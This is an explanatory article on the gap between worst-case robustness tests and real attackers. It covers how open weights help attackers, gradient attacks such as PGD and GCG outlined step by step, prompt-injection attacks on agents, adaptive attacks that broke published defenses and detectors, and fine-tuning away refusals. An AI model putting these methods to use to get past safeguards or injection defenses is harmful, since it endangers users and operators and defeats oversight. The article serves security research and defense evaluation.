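# How open weights, leaked models and AI-written attacks bring real attackers closer to worst-case tests

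## What is the gap between worst-case tests and real attackers?

Adversarial machine learning is the part of computer security that studies how people deliberately make machine learning systems fail and how designers can prevent it. Researchers in the field usually judge a defense by the worst-case standard, which is how well it performs against the strongest attack that a fully informed attacker can build. Few people who attack real systems are that well informed, so a defense may work much better in use than in tests. The difference between the two results is the worst-case gap. Critics of the standard think the gap is so wide that a company can learn little about its actual risk from the tests.

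### Attacks and attackers

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The best-known cases are photographs that a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) mislabels because of changes too faint for a person to notice. The idea predates modern neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past the filter while keeping it readable.

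Language models brought two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for someone else, and the model may follow them as if its user had written them. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that run code and use tools over many steps toward a goal, because an agent that follows the wrong instructions can send files or spend money.

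Tests of all these attacks commonly use two measures. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, and attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Neither number means much without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features the model looks at, the learning algorithm, and the weights. The weights are the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. A full-knowledge (white-box) attacker has the weights, the code and the details of the defense. This attacker can use the gradient to calculate which small change to an input will raise the model's error fastest, while others must guess.

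A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but Biggio and Roli point out that such an attacker always knows something about the target. For example, anyone who attacks a network that tells animals apart knows that it learned from pictures of animals. Grey-box attackers typically know the features and the kind of algorithm but lack the training data and the weights, so they collect similar data and train a surrogate model to stand in for the target. In a transfer attack, they build the attack on the surrogate and then use it on the real target.

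### Why the field came to demand adaptive attacks

Published defenses used to fail quickly under further testing. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defenses that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than first reported. One of the three, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why so many had looked strong.

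The usual test attack follows the gradient toward an input that the model gets wrong. A defense can spoil the gradient without removing the wrong answers. It may include a step that has no usable gradient, alter the input at random, or chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes extremely large. The attack then stalls and the defense scores a high robust accuracy, even though a different search could still find the inputs that the model gets wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed that they held against full-knowledge attackers. Seven relied on this effect. The researchers designed attacks for those seven, and broke six completely and one partially.

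One of the seven defenses randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues targeted the average over the random choices, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. Another defense recoded the pixel values and added adversarial training (training the model on attacked inputs). Its designers claimed 80% accuracy under attack, but it kept only 30%. Adversarial training alone reached 47% in the same study, so adding the recoding had made the model worse.

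They define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the designer has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of it. The argument for requiring adaptive attacks is that a single working attack is enough to break a defense, whereas the defender has to show that no attack works. If a defense survives earlier attacks, that shows only that those attacks fail against it.

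Even these testers, among the strictest in 2018, demanded less than the full worst-case standard. They asked for a realistic threat model and allowed a designer to keep the weights secret if the designer stated this when claiming robustness. But they argued that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and be able to query it. They also ruled out artificial limits on computing power, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defense more robust.

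### The objection that the tests are too pessimistic

Gilmer and colleagues criticized most defense papers for studying "toy games". In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only by less than a fixed amount. The group looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change, but found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. Subtly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car takes "a lot of effort and expertise" and may not work on the deployed system. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

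This complaint is mainly about what the attacker may do to the input, so giving the attacker the weights does not answer it. It has some experimental support. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained models on fast attacks that ignore real-world constraints, then tested them against realistic attacks, which took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to produce one example. The training protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) but brought little or no benefit for text classification and malware detection. A worst-case test with the wrong rules for changing the input can therefore miss the attacks that matter, however much the attacker knows.

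*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) best states the objection about knowledge and skill. The paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar where several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The researchers, who come from both universities and companies, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a phishing-page detector that a security company had in use. In July 2022 alone, the detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller set that the researchers examined by hand, the evasions were tricks known for decades.

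Apruzzese and colleagues also draw on Facebook's spam defenses, which work in layers that each mix machine learning with ordinary rules. The early layers stop attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries. The deep learning model is in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker has to get past every layer, and the system's response is delayed and hard to trace to one model. Research papers mostly attack a model on its own. They conclude that practitioners have had reason to give defenses against such attacks low priority, and that researchers should state threat models precisely and count what an attack costs.

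The phishing pages in the sample were ones the detector was uncertain about. A really good adversarial page would have passed as harmless with high confidence and been left out, so the sample leans toward clumsy attacks. The incident database similarly misses attacks that victims don't notice. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty on their closing slide, where their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)." The lack of reported cases suggests that gradient attacks were rare in 2022, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

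An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find adversarial examples, though having them reduces the number of trials. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could use fuzzing, which means trying random changes and keeping the ones that help.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) turns the objection into advice for companies. It rates evasion attacks, which alter the input at the time of use, by how much the attacker knows. It calls black-box and grey-box evasion "Realistic" and white-box evasion "Impractical", with a probability near zero for the average company. The argument is economic: an intruder who could alter a hospital's scans undetected to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record. The paper also cites a study in which grey-box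 attacks in realistic settings succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge.

Yet in their own case studies, a robust model does seem worth having when a company has already lost data to thieves, or when a product ships to users with the model inside, so that a determined attacker can take it apart. The verdict "Impractical" thus depends on the model staying private.

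Papers that propose new defenses still call full knowledge of the system unrealistic, often while testing against attackers who have it. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) says that real-world adversaries "can't achieve such an access", but evaluates its image classifier against white-box attacks because these are the most severe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tests about 2,200 configurations of models that detect intrusions in network traffic. It calls white-box access "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither see nor query such a system, but still grants attackers that access because a design that holds under harsh assumptions should hold under mild ones. Its description of attackers is plausible for an in-house detector trained on private data, but not for a system whose core anyone can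 download.

### A formula for the gap

Both camps can be right about their own part of the matter, and a little arithmetic shows how. Call an attacker capable if he or she can and does mount the kind of attack that the worst-case standard assumes. Then:

*expected attack success = (share of capable attackers × their success rate) + (share of the rest × their success rate)*

In a hypothetical example, capable attackers beat a defense 90% of the time and everyone else beats it 10% of the time. If the worst-case rate is also 90%, the gap is 90% minus the expected success rate across all real attackers.

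| Share of capable attackers | Expected attack success | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 79.2 points |
| 20% | 26% | 64 points |
| 50% | 50% | 40 points |

In the first row, the critics have a strong case, since a laboratory result of 90% is almost useless for predicting daily experience. In the last row, the same defense fails half the time, only because the mix of attackers has changed. The gap equals the share of less capable attackers multiplied by the difference between the two groups' success rates. It can therefore close if more attackers become capable or if the rest get better at what they already do, for instance through transfer attacks.

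The shares should be based on attempts rather than people, since one capable spammer who sends a million messages makes far more attempts than a thousand amateurs who send ten each. The formula gives an average, which suits losses that add up, such as spam or card fraud. When a single success causes the damage and the attacker can try again, the average understates the danger, and even a very small share of attempts by capable attackers can be enough to cause it.

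Raff and colleagues use a related calculation to decide whether a robust model is worth using. Robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a company has to decide how much accuracy to give up. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, and training costs nothing extra, the most it should give up is the ordinary model's accuracy times the share of all inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% hostile inputs, that is 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. The calculation also assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds. Correcting this requires the share of attackers who are capable, and in the first row of the table only about one attack in nine succeeds.

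### Knowledge, skill and effort

A "capable" attacker has to meet three conditions. Knowledge means having the weights, the code and the details of the defense. Skill is the ability to turn that knowledge into a tailored attack. Effort, or motive, is the willingness to spend the time and money even when there may be an easier way to reach the same goal, as with the stop sign.

Because all the conditions must hold at once, the capable share is a product. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of attackers have the weights and the other details, that a fifth of those have the skill to use them, and that half of those who could mount the attack think it worth the trouble. That makes 1%. If everything the attacker needs to know becomes public and nothing else changes, the capable share rises to 10%. If a new tool then doubles the skilled fraction, it reaches 20%, and if the tool gives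 the skill to everyone, 50%. The same tool without the publication would have brought the share only to 5%. (In reality the people who had the weights first were probably more skilled than those who come later, so publication alone would add less than this.)

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an attacker targeting a system that runs on one already has much of the knowledge that a white-box test assumes. Thefts and leaks can give attackers the same knowledge of closed models. Leaked details of a defense also narrow the gap, because an adaptive attack depends on them. AI agents that write tailored attacks reduce the skill an attacker needs, and they also reduce the effort, because machine time replaces an expert's working days.

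Ready-made tools have already changed other kinds of crime. Biggio and Roli give the example of phishing kits, which automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide fraudulent pages in them, so that people without technical training can run attacks at scale. Open weights, leaked models and AI-written attacks don't give anyone a motive, though. A spammer who gets through with misspelled words gains nothing from a better method. But when an attack becomes easier, it can be worth trying for people with less to gain.

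Researchers have also measured effort less than any other condition. In a review of 1,549 papers from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of these gave an attack's cost in money, and none counted human labor. Most attack papers instead count queries to the target, which can mislead because it leaves out the attacker's working time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise in the subject.

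### The true worst case and the measured one

The formula needs a success rate for capable attackers, but nobody knows that rate exactly. The true worst case is what the best possible attack would achieve. A test reports the measured worst case, which is the result of the best attack anyone has found so far.

Biggio and Roli describe white-box tests as giving "empirical upper bounds" on the damage. Those bounds hold for less informed attackers who use the same methods, but not for someone with a better method. Gilmer and colleagues call reported robustness scores "potentially loose bounds (in the wrong direction)". For the standard problem of small image changes, computing the exact worst-case damage is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known and most experts doubt that one exists. A mathematical proof can set an upper limit on the damage, and Athalye and colleagues left two defenses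 with such proofs out of their case study. For a defense without a proof, the true worst-case damage may be anywhere between the measured result and total failure.

A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, because an attacker with full knowledge can always ignore the extra information. Gilmer and colleagues call a result that violates this "hardness inversion". The recoding defense described earlier is an example. Its designers' white-box attack left the model 80% accurate, but attacks transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, a sign that the white-box attack had stalled.

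A test can assume that attackers know more than they do and still underestimate what they could do with that knowledge. For the defense that resized images at random, the measured success rate of full-knowledge attackers rose from 67.2% to 100% with a better attack, even though the defense had not changed. Better attack tools bring the measured worst case closer to the true one, so a longer record of successful attacks may reflect better testing as much as weaker defenses.

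## What can an attacker do with the weights that others cannot?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute its gradients, test attacks on a private copy, study any defense built into the model, and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A black-box attacker can do none of these. This seriously hinders attacks on some systems, but experiments suggest that it makes surprisingly little difference for others, including many language-model agents.

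### Following the gradient in an image

A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is. During training, the developer computes how the loss depends on the weights and adjusts them to lower it. An attacker with the weights can instead compute how the loss depends on the pixels of an image and adjust those to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* both to attack models and to train them to resist attacks.

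The attacker first sets a perturbation bound ε, the largest amount by which any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so with a bound of 4 a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 96 to 104, which a viewer is unlikely to notice. The attack then repeats one update:

*x*(t+1) = Π[ *x*(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, *x*(t), *y*) ) ]

Here *x*(t) is the image after t steps, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the weights, L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each round goes as follows:

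1. Run the image through the model and compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
2. Keep only the sign, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has gone past the bound back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection, Π.
4. Repeat until the loss stops rising.

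The attacker needs the weights for the first of these steps. An ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, typically takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. With the weights, a single backward pass gives the direction in which to change every number. Without them, getting the same information by changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for one step. Practical black-box attacks use shortcuts to reduce the number of queries, such as changing random squares of the image and keeping the changes that help, or working on a surrogate model.

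Mądry and colleagues tested whether the method gets stuck in poor solutions by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses fell within a narrow range with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, kept 46% accuracy against this method but 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

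*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) made the same comparison on ImageNet with a bound of 4. The white-box attack was AutoAttack, a standard suite for testing robustness, and the black-box attacks included transfer attacks and attacks that learn from queries.

| Adversarially trained model | AutoAttack success | Best black-box attack | Second-best black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (25.6 million weights) | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
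| Swin-L (196.5 million weights) | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

In both cases the weights roughly tripled the attacker's success. More queries did not help attackers without the weights much. With four times the query budget, two black-box attacks still did far worse against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than against an ordinary one. Two of the black-box attacks already fooled the ordinary model about 90% of the time, so having the weights could have added only about ten points. For images, then, the weights help an attacker most when the target has a real defense.

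The models that did better against AutoAttack also tended to do better against black-box attacks, so the worst-case test was a reasonable guide for choosing between defenses. The exception was a system that combined a robust model with a standard one. It came second of nine against AutoAttack, but several black-box attacks beat it more often than they beat models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect this happened because the standard model resembled the surrogates.

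### Why gradients help less with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The best-known gradient attack on such models is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker adds a string of tokens after a request that the model would normally refuse, and searches for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing. In outline:

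1. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position in the string, how much each possible replacement token would help.
2. Make a shortlist of the most promising replacements at each position.
3. Try out a random selection of these single-token swaps by running the model on each.
4. Keep the swap that actually worked best, and start again.

The third step is needed because the gradient gives poor estimates. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, such as raising a pixel from 100 to 101. An attacker can't change a token slightly, only swap it for another, and an estimate that is accurate for small changes may be badly wrong for a swap. The gradient therefore only narrows the search, and the attacker still has to test the remaining candidates by trial and error.

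GCG got harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests from Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model from 2023. In a stricter test, where the model had to output an exact string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for an earlier method, AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt uses the same kind of gradient estimate but picks one position in advance instead of considering them all, so the way an attacker searches can matter as much as the gradient.

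In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that a standard run of the search also takes 256,000 queries to the target model to optimize a string of only 20 tokens. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

Prompt injection is harder still, because the attacker needs the model to issue a correctly formed command to a tool, not just an agreeable opening. *Learning to Inject* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Planting the bare instruction worked 11.2% of the time and GCG raised this to 23.0%, but an attack that used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) did substantially better.

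The gradient attack takes more compute on larger models. *Heads of Security* (2026) used a white-box attack on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, and allowed 5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per attack, 50 times the budget for a smaller model. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per weight per token, the model would use that much compute to read about 36 million tokens. Because each attack took so much compute, the researchers ran only 20 test cases. The attack succeeded on 12 of them against the plain model and on 6 against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version trained further to ignore injected instructions.

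### Private trials and a view of the defense

A private copy of the model lets an attacker work by trial and error without the provider seeing the failed attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a 1% chance of noticing each hostile query. An attacker who needs 50 queries has a 60% chance of finishing unnoticed, but one who needs 800 has a chance of about 0.03%. With the weights, the attacker can run those queries on their own computer and send only the finished attack to the real target. This also helps with attacks that use only the model's outputs and not its gradients, because the attacker can generate those outputs privately.

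Knowledge of the defense is a separate advantage, though it often comes with the weights. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, measured how much it adds. They built agents on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B and tested eight defenses against prompt injection:

- Three detectors: a classifier trained for the purpose, a language model asked for a yes or no, and a filter that blocks improbable-looking text.
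- Four changes to the input: a warning to the model, markers around outside text, a repeat of the user's request, and a paraphrase of the outside text.
- Extra training of the agent's own model on examples of resisted attacks.

The attackers had the weights of both the agent and the defense. To get past a detector, for example, they searched for a string that would both make the agent obey and keep the detector from flagging anything. The trained classifier caught 61% of the original injections, but after the attackers adapted, it caught 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

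Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense, while ordinary injections had succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent with no defense.

Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defenses against GCG strings that they had optimized without regard to the defense. The attacker had the agent's weights in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of tailoring the attack to the defense.

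| Defense | Agent | GCG, ignoring the defense | GCG, adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for improbable text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The gain is between 26 and 52 points. The study included no black-box attacks for comparison, and it tested each defense alone. The researchers acknowledge that several detectors together might catch more.

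Some defenses, such as StruQ and SecAlign, are trained into the weights. They teach a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any that appear in the data. In *SecAlign* (2024), GCG broke two undefended models 89% and 97% of the time but rarely succeeded against SecAlign. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that this evidence rested mainly on a single injected instruction. It also reports that adapting GCG to the way these models structure their input raised the attack's score by about 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, against both defenses. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) attacked the model's attention heads, the internal parts that control how much each token draws on the others. This attack requires the weights, and it succeeded in 57.5% of 40 cases against a Llama-3 model with SecAlign.

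### Retraining the safeguards away

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a language model to refuse. By then it has learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about the subjects it will later decline to discuss. Zou and colleagues describe refusal training as an after-the-fact "repair" of a model that can already produce harmful content. Anyone with the weights can keep training the model on examples in which it complies, and each example shifts the weights a little further from refusal.

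A modest amount of training can change this sort of behavior considerably. Zhan and colleagues trained their Vicuna agent to resist injections, using examples from a benchmark of 1,054 cases, and the success rate of ordinary injections fell from 56% to 12%. An attacker with the weights could use the same method to make a model less safe, though undoing a particular model's refusals may take more or less effort.

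An attacker who has the weights of an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, which makes jailbreaks unnecessary. If a developer reports that the best-known jailbreak succeeds 2% of the time, that figure is irrelevant to this attacker. The attacker can also choose not to run a separate safeguard model. Access to the weights therefore lets an attacker remove the safeguards that were tested, as well as attack them more effectively.

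Retraining helps an attacker differently with prompt injection. Altering a private copy of Llama doesn't change the copy that reads the victim's email, but the attacker can retrain an open model to write attacks. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model of 4 billion weights to do this, using 100 cases from one dataset, and tested it on 13 datasets.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

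If attackers needed the weights, attacks without them should fail against good defenses. The broadest evidence on this comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, released in October 2025 by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They studied 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations of most of these defenses, attackers' success rates were near zero. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

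They used four kinds of attack. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model reads the method section of the defense's paper, proposes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again. Training reinforces the attacks that score well. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The human attack was a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

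Four of the defenses faced reinforcement learning:

- RPO, a protective prompt that its designers had optimized against known attacks, failed 98% of the time.
- Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed every time.
- StruQ also failed every time.
- Data Sentinel, which checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key, had reported almost no missed attacks. The attackers got past it in every case and made the model do their task instead of the assigned one, with over 80% accuracy.

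The researchers tested the other eight defenses against the search attack and the human contestants on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The remaining seven defenses can be used with any model, so the researchers combined them with several models.

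| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting (special markers in the text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
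| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

The medians cover only successful searches, but they are still far smaller than the 256,000 queries of a GCG run.

Together, the contestants broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack attempted, while the search attack broke 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 broke 75%. Most single attempts failed, though. In the contest's MELON challenge, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model. A defense with so few successful attacks might look excellent in a company's logs and still fail against a persistent attacker.

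### Which of these attacks needed the weights?

Only the gradient attack on RPO used the model's weights. It succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than reinforcement learning did against the same defense. Gemini-2.5 Pro and Model Armor are both closed, and the search attack beat them together 90% of the time without computing gradients.

Some of the other attacks relied on information that an ordinary outsider may not get. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities the target model assigned to particular outputs, and a hosted service may not reveal those. The search attacks on detectors used the detector's confidence score. But against Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, Meta-SecAlign and MELON, the search needed only what the agent wrote and did. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, and nobody told them whether a defense was present. A real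 attacker who plants text in an email can't watch the victim's agent, but could open an account with the same product and watch the agent there.

Yin and colleagues used stricter rules, under which their attack model saw only the target's replies and received one point for success and nothing for failure. At first, strong defenses blocked almost everything, so the model had few successes to learn from and began to repeat itself. The researchers rewarded variety while successes were rare and made each rare success count more in training. Against an 8-billion-weight version of Meta-SecAlign, the success rate stayed near zero with standard training but rose steadily with these changes. Across eight defenses, the modified attack beat seven other attacks, none of which used gradients.

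Knowledge of the defense made a bigger difference than gradients did. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and detects an attack if the agent takes the same action both times. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about the second run. Once the researchers gave it the paper and the implementation, it soon found text that did not trigger the malicious action in the second run, and success rose to 95%. An attacker could have gained those 19 points from a published paper, without any weights.

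The study has some weaknesses as a test of how much weights help an attacker. It allows only one direct comparison, because only RPO faced both a gradient attack and another kind. The reported success rate of more than 90% against most defenses also depends partly on the choice of model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack's success rates were between 47% and 81%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise those rates, but they did not show it. The weights might help more on models like GPT-5 Mini, but only its developer can check that for this model.

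They also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text, because in most of the chosen scenarios an injection couldn't have changed the plan. Such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Where they do apply, the protection comes from planning before reading, so knowing the model's weights wouldn't help an attacker get past it.

### Where the weights make the difference

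Meta-SecAlign-70B is the best model for comparing the two approaches on text, since researchers have tried both against it on AgentDojo. The white-box attack in *Heads of Security* succeeded on 6 of 20 cases, or 30%, and required enormous resources. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, with a median of 37 queries. The two groups used different samples of tasks, so the exact gap means little, but the samples probably don't explain why the search attack did better. This looks like another hardness inversion, as with the defense that recoded pixel values. The 30% reflects the weakness of gradient methods on text, and a developer who took it for the worst case would badly underestimate the model's vulnerability.

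In the worst-case formula, the gap between capable attackers who have the weights and everyone else is 28 points for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and about 17 for Swin-L. Image classifiers with real defenses are therefore the clearest case in which keeping the weights private protects the system. Other models with continuous inputs, such as sound, probably behave similarly, because an attacker can also change those inputs in small steps.

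Access to the weights helps an attacker most when the danger is misuse of the model itself and the only protection is refusal training or a filter that the user can switch off.

Gradients currently add little to prompt injection attacks on agents. The weights mainly let an attacker practice in private, which helps more when the real service limits queries or watches for attacks. An outsider who needs 14 queries can probably manage without that practice. Judging by MELON and the tests of Zhan and colleagues, knowing the details of the defense helps more than having the weights, and those details can leak even if the company's weights stay secure.

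## Which deployed systems already run on public weights?

When a product runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can get the weights without stealing anything. How much else the attacker knows depends on what the operator has added. Some companies serve a public model unchanged, while others fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes. A company can also sell a closed model but screen its inputs or outputs with a public safeguard model, which an attacker can study.

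### What the attacker knows and what stays private

| Product | What anyone can download | What the operator can keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, served unchanged | All the weights, with any refusals or resistance to injection trained into them | System prompt, tools and permissions, extra filters and their thresholds, query limits |
| Model fine-tuned from a public base | The weights of the base model | The changes to the weights, the fine-tuning data, and everything in the row above |
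| Closed model with a public safeguard model | The weights of the safeguard model | The main model, the blocking threshold, any written policy that the safeguard model applies |

The system prompt is the operator's standing set of instructions to the model.

Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks can all host the same public model for their customers, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out. An attacker with one private copy can therefore practice attacks on many products at once, which makes designing an attack more worthwhile.

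Even when an operator runs public weights unchanged, an attacker doesn't know everything about the system. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data and training code private. This hardly hinders an attack on the finished model, because the gradient depends only on the weights and the input. The operator's own additions are a bigger obstacle. According to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted" and relies on overlapping guardrails. A white-box test of the model alone would correctly reflect what an attacker knows about the model but leave out those guardrails.

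With a fine-tuned model, the attacker knows the starting point. Anysphere, the company behind the coding platform Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The weights of such a product are a sum:

*W = W₀ + ΔW*

Here *W₀* is the public base and *ΔW* is the private change, which can take relatively few numbers to specify. A common, efficient fine-tuning method keeps each large table of weights fixed and trains two narrow tables whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the two narrow tables may hold only 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many.

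Fine-tuning can still change a model's behavior considerably, as it did when Zhan and colleagues trained their agent to resist injections. An attack developed on the public base model and used against a fine-tuned product is therefore a transfer attack, although the two models are unusually closely related. The attacker also has to find out which base model the company used, which companies don't always publicize. The congressional investigators learned about three companies' models from written submissions, documents and in-person briefings.

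The best-known public safeguard models are Meta's Llama Guard family and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard classifies a message as safe or unsafe using a list of hazard categories, while gpt-oss-safeguard checks it against a written policy that the operator supplies. In both cases, an attacker can run the safeguard model on their own hardware and revise a message until it passes, without the operator seeing the failed attempts.

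Keeping the threshold secret gives only limited protection. Suppose a safeguard model gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1 and the operator blocks everything above a secret threshold. An attacker who gets the score down to 0.01 will pass whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.5. A secret policy is harder to get around, but an attacker can write several plausible policies and look for a message that passes them all. The trained detector that Zhan and colleagues tested caught few injections once attackers had its weights.

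Public weights also make it more realistic to assume, as Nasr and colleagues did in their tests, that attackers know a detector's confidence scores. Their search attack used these scores, which outsiders can compute for a public detector but usually can't see for a closed one. With the scores, attackers beat the closed detector Model Armor on Gemini-2.5 Pro about as often as they beat detectors with public weights, so Model Armor's main advantage when deployed may be that outsiders lack its scores.

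An attacker who gets past a safeguard model with public weights still has to make the closed main model do something harmful, and can't test that step offline.

### How many companies use open-weight models?

The highest recent figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to the model the customer chooses. In August 2026, 60% of its token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren takes the figure from a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, both Republican-led.

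OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since people who use a routing service are probably more willing than most to switch models for a better price. The figure also leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run open models on their own machines. The researchers stress the omission of this second group and warn that spending data from routing services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, gave a lower estimate for the whole market at the CES trade show in early 2026, saying that one in four tokens came from an open model (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run these models, so Huang has an interest in the trend.

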